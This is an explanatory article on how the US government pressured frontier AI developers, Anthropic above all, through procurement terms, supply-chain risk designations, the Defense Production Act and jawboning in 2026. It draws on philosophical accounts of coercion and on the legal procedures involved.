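# Informal State Coercion of AI Developers through Procurement and Selective Enforcement

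## What is informal state coercion, and when does pressure count as coercion?

Informal state coercion is pressure by government officials that relies on threats, or on the selective use of powers they already hold, instead of a law or rule that binds everyone. It became a central issue for AI in the United States in 2026, when the Department of War (the name the US Department of Defense has used since September 2025) declared the AI company Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Critics saw the decision as coercion, while defenders saw it as a buyer choosing its suppliers.

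The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, the term usually means OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also build such models, though, as do Chinese firms like DeepSeek.

Much of this pressure has an older name, jawboning, which means officials urging or threatening private parties to do something without formally ordering it. In *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026), the law professor Genevieve Lakier gives the classic case of President John F. Kennedy, who in the early 1960s used the prospect of antitrust investigations and lost Pentagon contracts to hold steel companies to a deal on prices. Some jawboning, such as a polite phone call, may not coerce anyone, and an agency can coerce a company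 without jawboning by punishing it without saying anything to it.

### Safety commitments

The demand peculiar to AI is that a developer change its safety commitments, its public promises to limit how its models are built, released or used. One common form of commitment is the usage policy, the contract terms that tell customers what they may not do with a model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to develop weapons with its models, including targeting software, or to track people's movements and communications without their consent. Anthropic may agree to looser terms with certain government customers, fitted to their mission and legal authority, if Anthropic itself judges the remaining safeguards adequate. This condition matters because a military customer may think the military should make that judgement.

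A frontier safety framework constrains the developer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", abilities with which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. Staff run early-warning tests for these abilities. Once a model reaches a critical level for misuse, the company must protect its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) against theft and judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it outside the company. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy.

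Anthropic and Google DeepMind both reserve the right to revise these texts as they learn more, so an official who dislikes a commitment can persuade the company to rewrite it rather than having to defeat it in court or in Congress.

### One government in several roles

The same government deals with a frontier developer in at least four roles. It is a customer, through Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). It is a regulator, or a would-be one, through Commerce Department agreements with the leading labs to test models before release. It also controls exports of chips and models, and as a prosecutor it can investigate a company and take it to court.

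An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can only take its business elsewhere, but a government may also use its other powers against the supplier. If refusing a request carries some probability *p* of provoking each of several losses *L*, the expected cost of refusal is *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + …, with one term for every power the government holds. Suppose a developer that refuses would certainly lose a $200 million contract and would face a 5% chance of an export hold that would cost it $4 billion in sales. The possible hold adds as much to the expected cost as the certain loss of the contract. Officials do not have to mention the hold for it to create pressure, as long as the executive they are dealing with knows it is possible.

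Something like this seems to have happened with Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House pressed Anthropic to hold the model back. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block a release, so the company could in theory have ignored the request. The request had force because refusing it could further damage an already poor relationship.

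Treating the government as a single actor can mislead, though, because these roles belong to different agencies with different legal mandates, and the people who run them disagree. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a White House in which one faction wanted an executive order on reviewing frontier models, and a former adviser, David Sacks, got the signing called off hours beforehand by calling the president. A hint from one official may have no real threat behind it, but the company cannot easily tell.

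The main levers are these:

- An agency can refuse to buy, let a contract lapse, or insist on an "any lawful use" clause, a term that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits.
- By a supply-chain risk designation, officials formally find that a supplier could endanger government systems, which lets agencies exclude it.
- By debarment, the ordinary procedure with notice and a hearing, they can bar a firm from federal contracts.
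- In a secondary boycott, they tell contractors to stop dealing with a targeted company.
- They can grant or refuse relief from tariffs on the equipment that a developer needs.
- They can grant, delay or withdraw permission to export chips or to give foreigners access to a model.
- The government can take an ownership stake in a company and gain a shareholder's influence over it.
- Investigators can practise selective enforcement, applying a valid law to some violators and sparing others for improper reasons.
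- Any official with a telephone or a public platform can jawbone.

Whitford (2026), reporting for the regulatory news service MLex in May, singled out federal contracts as the Trump administration's means of influence over frontier developers at the time. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes further, arguing that a government that picks the vendors and sets their terms is already governing the industry from within.

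### Rule, persuasion, bargaining, coercion

Four kinds of government influence are easy to run together. Only one of them is informal coercion.

A general rule is coercive because the state fines or imprisons those who break it. Philosophers from Hobbes to Kant thought that this coercion made justice possible. A rule differs from other forms of state coercion in that officials announce it beforehand, it covers everyone in the same position, and a court can measure the official's conduct against it. The export order of June 2026 lacked most of these features. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic announced on 12 June that the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and the company switched them off for every customer. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly restored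 access by letter on 26 June, he cited "significant progress" against risks that he did not specify, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The directive was a formal order under an existing power, but other developers could not have learned from it what was required.

Whether the government was right to step in remains an open question. Transformer argued that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy abilities that affect national security, and objected mainly to the improvised way officials intervened.

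An official who relies on persuasion gives a company reasons, perhaps loudly and in public, and does not penalize it for remaining unconvinced. Lakier accepts that much informal pressure is legitimate and even healthy, because it can make powerful firms answer to public concerns. Voters elect politicians to advance policies, so politicians should be able to keep promoting those policies in office.

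Hard bargaining leaves the other side worse off, but in a way that any counterparty is allowed to do. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gives the example, repeated in the course handout *Coercion* (2026), of a merchant who raises prices. Customers are worse off than they were last week, but the merchant is making a poorer offer, not a threat. The same is true of a buyer who says "these terms or no deal." Contract law has a way of identifying improper threats that is also useful for judging governments. Under one standard American test, a threat is improper when the resulting bargain is unfair and carrying out the threat would hurt the other side without significantly benefiting the party who makes it.

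An official coerces a target by threatening a harm that the target has a claim not to suffer. Whether pressure counts as coercion therefore depends on what the target has a claim to.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

The modern discussion starts with Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions. Put in terms of an official and a developer, where *A* might be "keeping the ban on weapons work", the official coerces the developer if and only if:

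1. the official aims to keep the developer from doing *A*;
2. the official communicates a claim to the developer;
3. the claim is that, if the developer does *A*, the official will bring about a consequence that makes doing *A* less desirable than not doing it;
4. the developer finds the claim credible;
5. the developer does not do *A*;
6. part of its reason is to make that consequence less likely.

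Under the fifth condition, a developer that holds out and takes the punishment has, oddly, not been coerced, because the official has only tried to coerce it. Most philosophers accept this, but others, such as Grant Lamond, look at what the coercer does and call the attempt coercive whether or not it works. That second usage fits the study of government conduct better, because the official decides whether to make the threat and the target's resolve affects only whether it works.

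Nozick's third condition does not yet separate threats from offers, because both can have the same form, as in "If you pay, I will give you a holiday; if not, I won't" and "If you pay, I will leave you unharmed; if not, I won't." The difference depends on how the outcome the recipient likes less compares with a baseline, the way things would or should go without the proposal. The travel agent makes an offer because a traveller who doesn't pay gets no holiday, which is normal, whereas the robber makes a threat because a pedestrian who doesn't pay gets hurt, which is worse than normal.

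"Normal" can mean either what the recipient of a proposal can predict or what morality requires. Nozick illustrated the ambiguity with a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is the beating the slave expects, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires, which is no beating at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book on coercion is the usual starting point today, put the moral baseline first. On his account, a proposal is coercive when the proposer threatens to make the recipient worse off than the recipient *ought* to be, often by violating a right, and the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in.

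The demand matters as well as the penalty. *Coercion*, Kiener's entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an employer who says "do your job or I will fire you", which is a legitimate proposal, and one who says "sleep with me or I will fire you", which is not, though the penalty is the same. Similarly, reporting a crime to the police is lawful, but it is blackmail, and wrong, to threaten to report it unless the criminal does you a favour.

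Because Wertheimer's approach treats coercion as wrongful by definition, it is hard to say that a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing anybody. People who deny that the government did wrong will also deny that it coerced anyone. Other philosophers keep the moral verdict out of the definition, as does the definition of informal state coercion given at the outset. It describes a method, so someone can call an act coercive and still defend it.

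### When nobody is entitled to the benefit

Government contracts, tariff exemptions and export licences are largely discretionary, which makes the baseline for judging coercion less clear. If a company has no right to a contract, it is unclear how losing one could leave it worse off than it ought to be.

Kathleen Sullivan, in *Unconstitutional Conditions and the Distribution of Liberty* (1989), thought the question of when pressure counts as coercion had no answer. She was writing about welfare and medical subsidies, which American governments may grant or withhold almost as they please. A programme that pays for childbirth but not for abortion makes no poor woman worse off if the baseline is no funding at all, but it does if the baseline is funding for all medical needs. A judge cannot choose between these baselines using the idea of coercion alone. Sullivan also thought that asking only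 about coercion was too narrow, since government can chill speech with pressure well short of it.

She proposed examining how the condition affects the balance of power, including whether it pushes private choices in the direction the state favours and whether it treats holders of different opinions unequally. She argued that the danger grows as government displaces other providers of the benefit. This applies to AI as well. A developer that loses a federal contract can sell to banks and hospitals, but only the federal government can issue export licences or waive American tariffs.

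Elhauge (2015), in *Contrived Threats v. Uncontrived Warnings*, kept the idea of coercion but changed the baseline to what the official would have done if threats had been impossible. Suppose an agency needs a model for work that the developer forbids and would have switched suppliers anyway. Telling the developer so is an "uncontrived warning", which can only help the developer by giving it a chance to keep the business. If the agency would have kept buying and speaks of leaving only to extract a change of policy, the threat is contrived and therefore coercive. The test needs no theory of what anyone deserves, but it depends on what the agency would have done otherwise, and the best witnesses to that are the officials under suspicion. As a partial remedy, Elhauge treats the lack of any independent reason for the threatened act as strong evidence that the threat is contrived.

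### Four invented cases

Suppose a developer's usage policy rules out some of an agency's work, and the agency lets the contract expire. Wertheimer would find no threat, since nobody has a right to be rehired. But if renewals had been routine and the agency had first warned the developer to change its policy, Nozick's method would count the warning as a threat, because renewal was the predictable course and the developer prefers that baseline. That looks like a fault in the method, as it would make many disappointed suppliers victims of coercion. For Elhauge, the answer depends on whether the agency really needed the forbidden uses. It may well have, since a national security memorandum of June 2026 told agencies to make sure that no vendor can block the use of AI systems on which the armed forces depend. On these facts alone, the case is hard bargaining.

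*The agency declines, and tells other firms to cut ties.* The developer has no right to those firms' business either. But it does have a strong claim that the state will not break up willing dealings without lawful grounds, so the order leaves it worse off than it ought to be. The order also cuts off the developer's alternatives. The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought coercers typically take control of the victim's other options in this way, so that the victim cannot both refuse and escape harm. This makes Wertheimer's second test, that the victim has no reasonable choice, much easier to meet. The agency's best defence is to point to a genuine security flaw, which it would have had reason to warn others about even if it wanted nothing from the developer.

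When an agency offers a developer a tariff exemption in return for a policy change, the proposal looks like an offer, because a developer that refuses pays what every other importer pays. But the government also set the tariff, and David Zimmerman argued that an offer can coerce when the person making it is also blocking the recipient's way to something better, like an employer who offers a castaway a pittance and prevents anyone from building a boat. A common reply is that the coercion then lies in the blocking rather than the offer, which would move the question to why the tariff exists. If it exists for reasons other than pressuring the developer, the exemption is still an offer. That could change if rivals received the exemption unconditionally, because equal treatment then becomes the natural baseline and the developer is being singled out. It could also change if officials add that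 refusal will bring a higher rate. The mixed proposal then counts as a threat, because refusing would leave the developer worse off than it would normally be.

*An agency opens an investigation the day after a critical speech.* This case does not meet Nozick's conditions for coercion, because nobody proposed anything. If the speech was the reason for the investigation, it is retaliation, meaning punishment for speech or conduct that the Constitution protects. The investigation may still act as a threat against further criticism, and other chief executives can take it as a warning even if no one contacts them. The moral baseline is also hard to set, because a company that broke the law has no right to be left alone but does have a claim not to be singled out for its opinions. Elhauge's question of whether the agency would have acted anyway fits this case best, and documents may answer it.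 A memo written before the speech that recommended the same inquiry would count heavily in the agency's favor, while evidence that staff had decided to close the file and were overruled overnight would count heavily against it.

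## How can a government use its purchasing power against an AI developer?

An agency that buys from a developer can use the terms of the purchase, or the prospect of ending it, to change how the developer behaves. American law gives agencies a great deal of freedom to do this. The starting point is the Supreme Court's 1940 decision in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel*. The case concerned a New Deal law that required companies selling to the government to pay at least the prevailing minimum wage in their locality. Labor Secretary Frances Perkins defined the steel industry's localities so broadly that some mills would have had to raise wages to keep federal business. Several companies sued and lost. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the government, like a private business, may choose its suppliers and set the terms on which it buys. The Court saw the wage law as an instruction from Congress to the government's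 own purchasing agents, which suppliers had no right to enforce.

Later statutes gave suppliers access to the courts. In 1952 Congress let companies challenge wage decisions like the one Perkins had made. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 allows courts to set aside agency action that is arbitrary or unlawful, and in 1970 the federal appeals court in Washington held that a losing bidder could sue under it. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires agencies to hold open competitions unless an exception applies. Other statutes require agencies to prefer commercial products that meet their needs, and to publish procurement policies for comment when those policies significantly affect contractors.

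Government agencies remain free to choose their suppliers. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly against the government, but Judge Rita Lin accepted that the department may select whichever AI vendor it likes. Procurement statutes also regulate how an agency buys much more than they regulate what it decides it needs. If an agency can reasonably explain why it needs a model for choosing targets, a developer whose usage policy forbids that work does not meet the requirement.

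### From unwelcome terms to exclusion

The buyer's tools run roughly from mild to harsh, and the procedural protection does not rise steadily with the harm.

| Tool | Who decides | Notice owed | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the terms | The contracting officer, within agency policy | The published solicitation | Protest before bids are due, to Congress's audit agency (the GAO) or the Court of Federal Claims |
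| Not renewing | The contracting officer | Usually none | Contract claim, with proof of bad faith or abuse of discretion |
| Terminating for convenience | The contracting officer | Written notice, with no minimum period | Same as for non-renewal |
| Removal from a purchasing schedule | A contracting officer at the General Services Administration (GSA) | 30 days in writing | Same as for non-renewal |
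| Suspension | The agency's suspending official | Notice when it takes effect, then 30 days to respond | Appeal to that official, then federal district court |
| Debarment | The agency's debarring official | Notice with reasons, 30 days to respond, and a hearing if facts are in dispute | Appeal to that official, then federal district court |
| Exclusion in practice | Any official whom buyers heed | None in practice | Lawsuit, if the company can prove the exclusion |

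Many federal contracts run for a short base period, followed by options that only the government can exercise, so an agency can let an option lapse without breaching the contract. Newer AI deals make leaving even easier. GSA, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, expanded its agreement with Anthropic on 27 October 2026, while the company was still fighting the Pentagon in court. According to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026), agencies get 40% off, pay by usage and commit to no minimum purchase. An agency buying on these terms can stop ordering if it has a dispute with its supplier, which leaves the supplier almost nothing to contest.

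Termination for convenience lets the government end a contract early even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The contractor recovers payment for work done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not the profit it expected on the rest. A developer that had earned $20 million under an agreement with a $200 million ceiling would have no claim to the other $180 million. Courts presume that officials act in good faith, so a developer challenging the termination would need strong evidence of an improper motive, most of which would be in the agency's files. The developer may also be unable to bring the claim itself, because a subcontractor ordinarily has to persuade the firm that holds the contract to sue. The Pentagon, for example, used Anthropic's model Claude through partner companies' platforms.

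GSA's purchasing schedule is a catalogue of contracts with pre-negotiated prices. GSA's standard terms let either side cancel a contract on 30 days' notice. Agencies may still buy from a firm that has left the catalogue, but they have to find another contract or run their own procurement, and many will choose a competitor to avoid the extra work.

Suspension and debarment bar a firm from new business across the executive branch. Under subpart 9.4 of the government's purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, an official may debar a firm for fraud, antitrust crimes, serious breach of contract or any other cause grave enough to cast doubt on its "present responsibility". Debarment generally lasts up to three years. Suspension is a temporary measure during an investigation and ends after 12 months, or 18 at most, unless legal proceedings have begun. The regulation allows both only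 to protect the government, "not for purposes of punishment". Declining a contract term seems unlikely to count as a cause for either. A developer that refuses to sell for some purpose has broken no promise, so an official would have to rely on the catch-all ground and defend that choice on a record.

These protections grew out of a gap left by *Perkins*. In *Gonzalez v. Freeman* (1964), the appeals court in Washington agreed that nobody has a right to a government contract, but held that an agency may not bar a firm from competing without fair procedure. The ruling partly answers the legal problem of discretionary benefits by giving companies a claim to a fair chance at a contract.

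Officials can avoid the formal procedure for excluding a contractor by never announcing the exclusion. Courts call this de facto debarment. In *Old Dominion Dairy v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), the federal appeals court in Washington sided with a dairy that had lost military contracts because officials privately doubted its integrity. They had not told the company about the accusation in time for it to reply. Such cases are hard to prove, because each lost contract can look like an ordinary choice between suppliers. In Anthropic's case, unusually, President Trump announced on 27 February 2026 that the government would not do business with the company again. Judge Lin held that the government owed Anthropic a chance to respond before imposing its measures, which also included a security designation. In a separate case, the same appeals court upheld the company's removal from the Pentagon's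 supply chain, and Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that contractors might now be warier of publicizing disputes.

### Contract terms as AI policy

Standard contract clauses are the mildest tool, but they can have the widest effect because they apply to every vendor at once. Three sets of terms matter most for AI developers.

President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only large language models that meet two "unbiased AI principles". The models must be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, so a developer can keep some value judgments in its model by disclosing them. In December 2025 the White House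 budget office issued memo M-26-04, which requires vendors to supply documentation and agencies to revise their purchasing policies.

Both remained in force in the autumn of 2026. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon's head of contracting policy told buyers on 20 October that compliance was mandatory, and gave them template language for solicitations and contracts. Buyers must obtain enough information to judge whether a model complies.

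The government has a reasonable interest in accurate tools, and its critics mostly accept this. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’* that testing models for bias was hard to criticize. But she objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people, so an official could use the label to reject a vendor for other reasons. The order applies equally to all vendors, but its vagueness leaves room for selective pressure.

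The second set of terms comes from the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also ordered benchmarks for model "objectivity" within 90 days. A primary criterion for future purchases will be whether a vendor can deliver its newest models within 30 days of public release. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of using models that do not reliably do what people intend.

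One argument for such a clause is that elected officials, unlike software companies, answer to voters for military decisions. A buyer that plans operations around a model also needs to know that the supplier will not object halfway through. The main argument against the clause is that the law may lag behind the technology. Anthropic told the Pentagon that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. If so, a requirement that uses be lawful is a weak limit in the cases that worry the developer.

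The 180-day period ended on 8 July 2026. It is unclear whether every contract now has the clause, but the national security memorandum of June 2026 kept the same policy.

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have extended a similar rule to civilian agencies. It required vendors to grant an "irrevocable" licence to use their systems for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. A system could not refuse a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", although vendors would not have to retrain their models. The contractor was also responsible for the developer's compliance, so the terms could bind a developer that had never dealt with GSA. In a comment letter, *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) expressed "grave concerns" about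 changes including this licence.

GSA retreated on much of this. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June draft limited the licence to the work defined in each contract and to the model's commercially available features. The draft also gave a contractor written notice and a chance to fix violations of the unbiased AI principles before it could owe the costs of removing its system.

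The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", a departure from the usual regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists the changes since June, which do not include a return to the broad licence. GSA removed most references to the unbiased AI principles and now asks for "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity. It also capped a contractor's liability for removal costs at 25% of the order concerned. The final text is harsher in one respect, because it lets the government suspend a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension until the vendor fixed performance problems.

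The clause still overrides a developer's own terms where the two conflict, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA planned to add the clause to its purchasing schedule on 6 November, which would extend it to firms already on the schedule. Even so, the draft's history suggests that public comment can moderate a buyer's demands. The Pentagon issued its January directive as an internal order, without public comment.

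### Can the government compel a sale?

A developer can refuse all of these terms if it is willing to lose the business. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, may take away that choice. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes several powers in the act's first title. The president can put defense orders ahead of a company's other orders, which agencies do routinely. The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as seem necessary for national defense. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when it rationed metals such as copper and aluminum. President Biden used a different title, on information gathering, to make AI companies report on training and safety tests.

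Hegseth raised the Act in a February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic over the company's usage limits. Whether the Act could force a developer to supply a model without those limits depends largely on whether the unrestricted model counts as the same product.

On the government's reading, it does, because the weights and abilities are identical and only the contract changes. Congress allowed the president to set conditions, and conditions naturally include terms of use. The facts about Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, support this argument. Judge Lin's ruling describes the usage policy for Pentagon work as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce, so deleting it would require no engineering.

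Anthropic could reply that it sells a restricted service and does not offer an unrestricted one to anyone, so the government is demanding a new product. Regulations under the Act generally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale", but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also tend to doubt that Congress granted sweeping powers in ambiguous language. An expert quoted by the Associated Press said that no government had used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service, or to make it produce something it considered unsafe.

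Rozenshtein thinks neither side is certain to win, but that the breadth of the allocation power favors the government. That seems right for contractual limits, but much less convincing if officials demand that a developer retrain a model to remove restraints learned in training, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The government could answer that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But a judge in New York refused to use an older and vaguer statute to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, and courts might hesitate here too. Forced retraining could also raise a free-speech claim if courts treat a developer's training choices as expression.

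A developer that received such an order would probably comply under protest, since willful refusal is a crime, and ask a court within days to block it. The Act is also temporary. Its last extension before the dispute ran through September 2026, so Congress would have to extend it again for the government to issue a later order. The government never tested these arguments against Anthropic. Lawfare reported that by 27 February the government had apparently dropped the threat and turned to the security designation instead.

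## What does a supply-chain risk designation do?

A supply-chain risk designation lets an agency exclude a supplier from certain purchases, including as a subcontractor to other firms, because someone might use the supplier's products to tamper with government systems. Two statutes give agencies this power, and the Pentagon used both against Anthropic in March 2026.

Congress passed the first version of the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010. It gave the power only to the military, out of concern that a globalized technology industry had exposed the Pentagon's networks to attack. The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives a similar power to every executive agency. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment called it "rarely used".

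| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | The secretary of defense, or the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
| Definition of the risk | Sabotage by "an adversary", who might also add unwanted functions with malicious intent "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage by "any person", who might also add unwanted functions with malicious intent, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
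| What it covers | National security systems, and information technology bought for inclusion in them | Information technology generally, including cloud services, telecommunications and products with embedded software |
| Notice and reply | None in the statute | Notice of the recommendation, then 30 days to reply |
| Urgent procedure | None, since there is no notice to postpone | The agency may act first and hear the supplier afterwards |
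| Less intrusive measures | Written finding that none is reasonably available | The same |
| Reports to Congress | Notice of each decision, including the milder measures considered | The same, plus an annual summary |
| Court review | Ordinary suit in a federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |

### "An adversary" or "any person"

For an American AI developer, the most important difference is who might do the tampering. Section 3252 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, limits the danger to acts of "an adversary" but does not define the word. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying the law described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". A domestic company that openly refuses a contract term is hard to fit into that list.

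Section 4713 covers "any person", so an agency need not show that the supplier is hostile or foreign. Congress also changed the verb from "subvert", which means to undermine, to "manipulate", which can mean either to tamper with something or simply to control it. In September 2026 the appeals court in Washington chose the second meaning, over a dissent, and upheld Anthropic's exclusion without asking about the company's motives, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case. If the ruling survives Anthropic's request for a rehearing, a company could be a supply-chain risk under section 4713 for enforcing limits that it announced in public.

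### What an agency must do first

Under section 3252, the secretary must consult procurement or other relevant officials, make a written finding that exclusion is necessary, and notify the congressional committees. Until December 2024, the statute also required the Pentagon's acquisition chief and chief information officer to recommend the action jointly, based on an intelligence official's assessment that the risk was "significant", and barred the secretary from delegating the decision below each service's senior acquisition official. Congress dropped those conditions, but the Pentagon's regulations still require the intelligence assessment, so a designation can satisfy the statute and still break the department's rules.

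The supplier has no statutory right to hear the accusation beforehand. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suggested that Congress omitted this right because it expected most targets to be foreign actors without due process rights. The secretary may also withhold the grounds for a decision if disclosing them would endanger national security more than withholding them. The supplier then cannot file a bid protest, the usual way for a company to contest a purchasing decision.

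Section 4713 gives the supplier more procedural protection. The agency's chief acquisition and information officers must first make a joint recommendation. The agency then tells the supplier about it, shares as much of the underlying information as security allows, and considers any reply before deciding. Its written decision must specify whether it applies to one procurement or to a class of them. If an agency head finds an urgent national security interest, the agency can exclude the supplier immediately, but must give notice and consider any reply as soon as practicable. The supplier then has to persuade officials to reverse a decision they have already made, and it may have lost customers by then.

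A supplier then has 60 days from notice to ask the appeals court for review, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). Because the two statutes send cases to different courts, a company designated under both has to bring two lawsuits, which can have different outcomes.

Both statutes require the agency to conclude that no milder measure would be enough. With an AI model, milder measures might include testing each new version before use or running it on government servers the developer cannot access. An agency could also stop buying the model, which would address most concerns about its own systems. The requirement is a useful check on pretext because an official whose real aim is to punish a company will have trouble explaining why a milder measure was inadequate.

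### What a designation cannot do

Both statutes authorize particular steps during procurement, not a general blacklist. Under section 3252, the Pentagon may reject a supplier that fails its security qualifications or scores badly on supply-chain risk in a competition. It may also bar a contractor from using the supplier as a subcontractor. It can take these steps only in purchases whose terms already address supply-chain risk, and only when buying national security systems or technology that goes into them. These systems include those used for intelligence, military command or weapons.

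The Pentagon can order a shipbuilder to remove a designated model from a warship's targeting software. But section 3252 does not apply if the shipbuilder's human resources department uses the model to draft job advertisements, and the regulations exclude equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its contract. *ICYMI*, a client note from the law firm Wiley, makes a similar point about Claude. The Pentagon would need some other authority to make contractors stop using a designated model in ways that fall outside the designation.

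Section 4713 covers much more technology, so an agency could use it to exclude a model from ordinary office software, but each agency head controls only that agency's purchases. A government-wide ban under the 2018 act requires separate exclusion orders from the secretaries of defense and homeland security and the director of national intelligence. As Lawfare pointed out, they can issue these orders only after an interagency review, with 30 days' notice to the company and a chance to respond.

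An agency also cannot use either statute to impose a secondary boycott. A contractor may have to keep a designated model out of the product it sells to the agency, but it can keep buying the model for its other work and investing in the company that makes it. Section 3252 does not authorize Defense Secretary Hegseth's February 2026 demand that military contractors end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

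### Why customers and investors may leave anyway

A contractor will often find it cheaper to drop a designated supplier than to work out which uses remain legal. Suppose a firm earns $50 million a year from the Pentagon and uses a designated model only for marketing. Replacing the model would cost $200,000. If the firm's lawyers see even a 1% chance that it will lose the Pentagon's business by keeping the model, the expected loss is $500,000, so the firm switches. The lawyers may know that the designation does not cover marketing but worry that some contracting officers will think it does.

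Contractors may not know where they are using a developer's models, because developers sell them through cloud platforms and other companies build them into their products. The cost of checking adds to the pressure. A bank or hospital with no federal contracts has less to fear, but its managers may read an official finding of "risk" as a judgement on the product's safety, even if the officials examined only military uses. Investors have to allow for the chance that the restrictions will spread.

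Anthropic's experience fits this account. According to the district court's ruling, more than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the government's measures, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Anthropic feared that if the measures stood, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars in total revenue in 2026.

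These figures do not isolate the effect of the designation. President Trump's ban on federal use of Anthropic's products probably explains the Food and Drug Administration case better, and Hegseth's post threatened contractors more broadly than the law allowed. The revenue estimates are Anthropic's own forecasts, made for a lawsuit, and a preliminary injunction limited the damage starting in late March. But the caution continued after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision in September. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to eliminate Anthropic products entirely.

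### Earlier targets

Anthropic was apparently the first American company that the government publicly designated under either statute. Earlier uses of section 3252 may have gone unnoticed, since the Pentagon can keep its reasons confidential. The best-known exclusions before 2026 used other legal powers and targeted foreign companies.

In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to find and remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Officials feared that the Russian government could use the software's deep access to computers for spying. The department gave Kaspersky a chance to respond before removal began, but Congress soon banned its products from federal systems by statute. Kaspersky argued in court that Congress had punished it without a trial, and lost in 2018. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned new sales of Kaspersky software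 to anyone in the United States, which no supply-chain designation could do.

In 2018, Congress passed a law that stopped agencies from buying equipment made by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. From August 2020, the law also stopped agencies from contracting with companies that used Huawei equipment in significant parts of their systems, even for work unrelated to the government. This is close to the boycott of Anthropic that Hegseth demanded, except that Congress voted for the Huawei ban. The law bans such contracts explicitly, which is good evidence that a power merely to exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases does not extend to them.

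The first exclusion order under the 2018 act did not come until 2025. The director of national intelligence reportedly issued it against Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software, and it covered only intelligence agencies' purchases. A government-wide ban would require this kind of order, rather than a section 4713 designation, from all three officials.

### The Chinese military companies list and the Hesai ruling

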